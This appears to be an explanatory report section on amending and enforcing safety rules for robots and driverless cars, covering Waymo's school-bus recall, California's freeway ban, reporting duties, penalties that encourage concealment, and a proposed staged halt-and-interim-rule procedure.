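Drafters also need to find the cases that the amendment makes worse. They can run the old and new rules side by side on ordinary days and examine every decision that differs. In the hospital, slowing from 1.5 to 1 metre per second for three metres on each side of a door adds two seconds, so a delivery that passes fifteen doors takes half a minute longer. That hardly matters for a routine dose, but it might for blood going to an operating theatre. The drafters can then decide whether to accept the delay, exempt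 urgent deliveries or have a porter carry the blood. If they exempt urgent deliveries, they have to test that exception too, because the robots moving fastest are the most likely to hit somebody.

Finally, people have to be able to read the amended rules. At six characters a word, the best-scoring constitution is about 50,000 words long and would take four hours to read. The science fiction rules, after two rounds of amendment, take about ten minutes to read and scored two points lower. Sermanet and colleagues want humans to review and edit every constitution before a robot uses it, but few reviewers could remember 50,000 words well enough to notice a contradiction. A hospital could test readability by giving its nurses the rule and ten situations, and checking whether they reach the same answers as the drafters.

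The freeway exception is easy to read and would have changed nothing on Fifth Street, a city street. Its flaw is that it removes protection for anyone trapped under a car on a freeway. A drafter could instead require the car to stay still and the remote staff to ask the police to close the lane. A lorry could still hit the car before the police arrive, so the drafter would have to estimate whether that happens more often than a car stops on top of someone on a freeway.

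## Who changes the rules, how fast, and who enforces them

A rule change protects people only once someone with power over the robots adopts it. A manufacturer can do that in weeks, while a standards committee may take more than a decade. An accident board can only ask others to act.

| Body | Case | Time it took | What the body can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (Waymo) | Cars that drove past stopped school buses | 56 days from the first known event to the last software update | Change every car it owns |
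| Licensing authority (California DMV) | Cars in closed freeway lanes | 6 days from the incident to the ban | Restrict, suspend or revoke a permit in one state |
| Vehicle safety regulator (NHTSA) | The same school-bus violations | 25 days to open an investigation, with questions still open a year later | Demand records and recalls |
| Accident board (NTSB) | The Uber crash in Tempe | 20 months | Recommend |
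| Standards committee (ISO) | ISO 10218 | 14 years between editions | Publish a text that laws and contracts may adopt |

The times differ partly because the tasks differ. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) only had to decide that the cars were too dangerous for freeways, whereas Waymo had to find and correct a fault. An ISO committee has to agree on requirements that suit thousands of different installations.

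### Recalls and permits

In the United States, a vehicle maker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and repair every affected vehicle for free. This is a recall, even if the repair is a remote software update. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative, demand the company's records and order a recall, which the company can fight in court. If NHTSA doubts that a repair worked, it opens a recall query, which can lead to a demand for another recall. The vehicles usually stay on the road in the meantime.

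A regulator can restrict a company faster through a permit, because the company can't operate without one. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added the freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026 and has not said when its review might end. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo has to prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The DMV therefore doesn't have to find out what is wrong with the software. The DMV's authority covers only California, but Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

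The same department took eight years to overhaul its general rules. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the new regulations the most significant update since the DMV first allowed driverless cars in April 2018. Police previously had no driver to ticket when an empty car broke a traffic law. Under the new regulations, they have been able since 1 July 2026 to issue a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must answer within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* explains that repeated or severe violations can lead to gradually tougher measures, up to the loss of the permit. The DMV can now build up a record of small violations before one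 leads to an injury.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. Waymo had programmed its cars to do this, and also not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, these two rules came into conflict after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

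Because of the new predictions, the second rule applied in different situations, even though nobody had rewritten either rule. An engineer who checked only the two rules would have missed the change.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of the problem from the news, after an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving round a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The regulator opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

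Waymo's engineers traced the fault that month. On 30 October a company committee decided not to wait for the next scheduled release, and Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. From then on, the cars were supposed to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of its way. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after updating the last car, so the recall documented a repair that was already complete. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

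The fix did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. The car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped. Ranking the rules correctly in the November update could not have prevented this violation, because the worker had in effect told the car that the school-bus rule did not apply.

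NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars on 6 November 2026 over school bus safety violations. School officials had recorded 19 violations in Austin, including one while a pupil was crossing the street, and six in Atlanta. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete.

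The update may have reduced violations even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was longer. Suppose there were 20 violations in the eight weeks before the update was complete and 24 in the sixteen school weeks after it. More than half would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 40 percent. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

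Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is some evidence that later changes worked better than the first, but schools close for the summer, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches the violation. The recall query should show whether the later violations came from the old conflict between rules, remote workers' mistakes or something else.

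### Boards that recommend and committees that publish

The NTSB published its account of the remote worker's answer fifty days after the incident. Determining the probable cause takes longer, and the board then issues recommendations that Waymo is free to reject. This lack of power helps the board gain some trust. It made both Waymo and the Austin school district parties to the investigation, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a company has less to lose by cooperating.

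Standards committees are slow because experts from many countries comment and vote on successive drafts. Some of the delay is justified, because a factory may run a robot for fifteen years, and its engineers could not design to a standard that changed every year. But the delay also leaves known gaps open. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for licensing robots, still lists the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, as the relevant one, although home robots have changed a great deal since 2014.

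ISO can publish an interim document while it works on a full revision, as it did with the contact limits for collaborative robots. It has no inspectors and relies on laws, customers' contracts and courts to enforce its standards.

### Who has to report an accident

Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The version in force since 16 June 2025 kept the basic structure and eased some duties, though some people had expected the Trump administration to repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* explains that companies now have five days, rather than one, to report the most serious crashes. Under an earlier version, a company that failed to report risked penalties and a civil action, according to Buchalter's *NHTSA's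 Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023).

The order can work quickly. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, and the regulator opened an investigation into this single event. But the order covers crashes, so it does not apply when a car passes a school bus without touching anyone. That is why the regulator had to rely on television to learn of the first school-bus violation, which Waymo could detect through its own monitoring.

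The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health, within 15 days of learning of them, or ten if somebody has died. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most robots count as machinery, so their high-risk requirements, which cover matters such as design and human oversight, will come through the Machinery Regulation instead. The reporting duty is in a different part of the AI Act, so it may not apply to many robot makers.

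If a factory robot in the United States kills a worker, the employer must tell OSHA, the workplace safety agency, within eight hours. It has 24 hours to report an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. The robot's manufacturer may never hear of the accident, and other factories with the same robot probably won't. The maker of a household robot must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if it learns of a defect that could seriously injure someone. However, parents have no duty to tell anyone if the robot swings a pan and narrowly misses their child's head, so the maker may never find out.

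### Punishing harm without silencing witnesses

Heavy penalties give a company a reason to be careful, and also a reason to keep quiet. Let F be what a company loses if it reports an incident, C what it loses if it hides the incident and the regulator finds out, and q the chance of being found out. Hiding pays if

qC < F.

If the regulator discovers one hidden incident in ten, the penalty for hiding an incident has to be more than ten times the penalty for the incident itself to deter hiding. That is feasible if the penalty for the incident is a modest fine. If it is the loss of the permit, and with it the whole business, the regulator has nothing ten times worse to threaten. California suspended Cruise's permits partly because the company failed to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian. That punished concealment, but a company that expects to lose its permit either way has little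 reason to report an incident.

Aviation reduces the penalties for people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, pilots from another airline had narrowly escaped the same mistake. Their airline warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of such incidents and removed the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

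Critics of such protection worry that forgiveness makes people careless. The exclusions address much of this worry for pilots, who also have their own lives at stake. A robot manufacturer differs because it profits from selling the robot while other people get hurt. It would make sense to protect the nurse who reports that a delivery robot nearly hit someone, and the engineer who reports a shortcut in testing, but keep the manufacturer liable for injuries and fine it heavily for hiding them.

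Eide and Holt propose a stricter system for robots. Each permission would cover one robot, one type of task and one site. A minor injury or a near miss would suspend the permission automatically, and an injury that required treatment would revoke it. Managers would have no chance to argue, as Cruise's did, that the evidence was too weak for a halt. In one example, a robot would earn its full permission after 400 supervised hours with at most 0.25 human interventions per 100 hours, or one in total. A hospital short of porters would have a strong reason not to record a second intervention, or to describe a near miss as a pause. The paper presents these thresholds as unvalidated proposals.

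Robots have an advantage over pilots because they can record their own near misses. If the robot sent its log straight to an independent body, staff would not have to choose between reporting honestly and keeping the robot. The log would still omit whatever the robot failed to detect, as when the Cruise car did not identify the woman's legs, so the nurse's report would still be useful.

### Halt, investigate, set an interim rule, then decide

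A staged procedure could combine the speed of a permit authority with the care of an accident board. The dangerous activity would be halted first, and an investigator would look for the cause. The regulator would then impose an interim rule with an expiry date, and make a permanent change only if tests supported it.

In the school-bus case, Waymo could have halted only part of its service by keeping its cars off school-bus routes during the few hours each day when the buses run. If it had done so when NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October, it would have avoided most violations over the next month, though some passengers would have had longer journeys.

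Once engineers had found the conflict between the two rules, an interim rule might have read: "For the next 90 days, stop for any school bus standing in the road, and stay stopped until it drives off." This rule is too broad because it ignores whether the lights are flashing, so a car could wait all afternoon behind an empty bus that had broken down. But in January, the car would have needed to ask a remote worker only whether the vehicle was a school bus, not about its signals. People might accept such long waits for 90 days, with a remote worker to sort out the worst cases, but not indefinitely.

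Meanwhile, engineers could have run the corrected software in the background and recorded what it would have done at each bus. Suppose the old software had passed one stopped bus in 500. By the 3/n formula, 1,500 correct decisions in a row would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the new software passed stopped buses less often. A fleet that met 100 stopped school buses a day would reach that number in fifteen school days. The company could then have replaced the interim rule well before it expired, if the background test also included the remote workers' answers.

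The procedure works less well for rare severe failures like the Cruise dragging, because no 90-day trial could measure how often they happen. When the interim rule expired, the regulator would have to rely on tests of the mechanism, such as placing a dummy under a car. If nobody had finished those tests by then, letting the rule lapse would bring back the danger because an investigator was slow, while renewing it automatically would make it permanent without anyone having decided that it should be. For a severe danger, the safer default is to return to the halt and require the regulator to publish its reasons if it extends the interim rule instead.

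Existing systems contain parts of this procedure:

| System | Halt | Investigation | Interim rule that expires | Permanent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Yes, through the permit | Reviews the company's evidence | No, the freeway restriction has no end date | Yes, but slowly |
| NHTSA | Usually left to the company | Yes | Not as part of a recall | Recall of the defective product |
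| NTSB | No | Yes | No | Recommends only |
| OSHA | Through a court | Yes | Yes, for six months | Yes |
| ISO | No | No | Yes, for up to six years | New edition of a standard |

ISO's version is a "publicly available specification", which a committee can issue faster than a full standard. Within six years, ISO must turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

OSHA has legal powers for all four stages, but no standard written specifically for robots. It can issue emergency temporary standards that take effect at once, and is then supposed to replace them with permanent ones within six months. To issue one, OSHA must show that workers face a grave danger, and courts have blocked several of these standards. One crushed hand in a workshop would be very unlikely to meet that requirement, so the workshop, its insurer and the robot arm's manufacturer would have to agree on an interim rule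 themselves.
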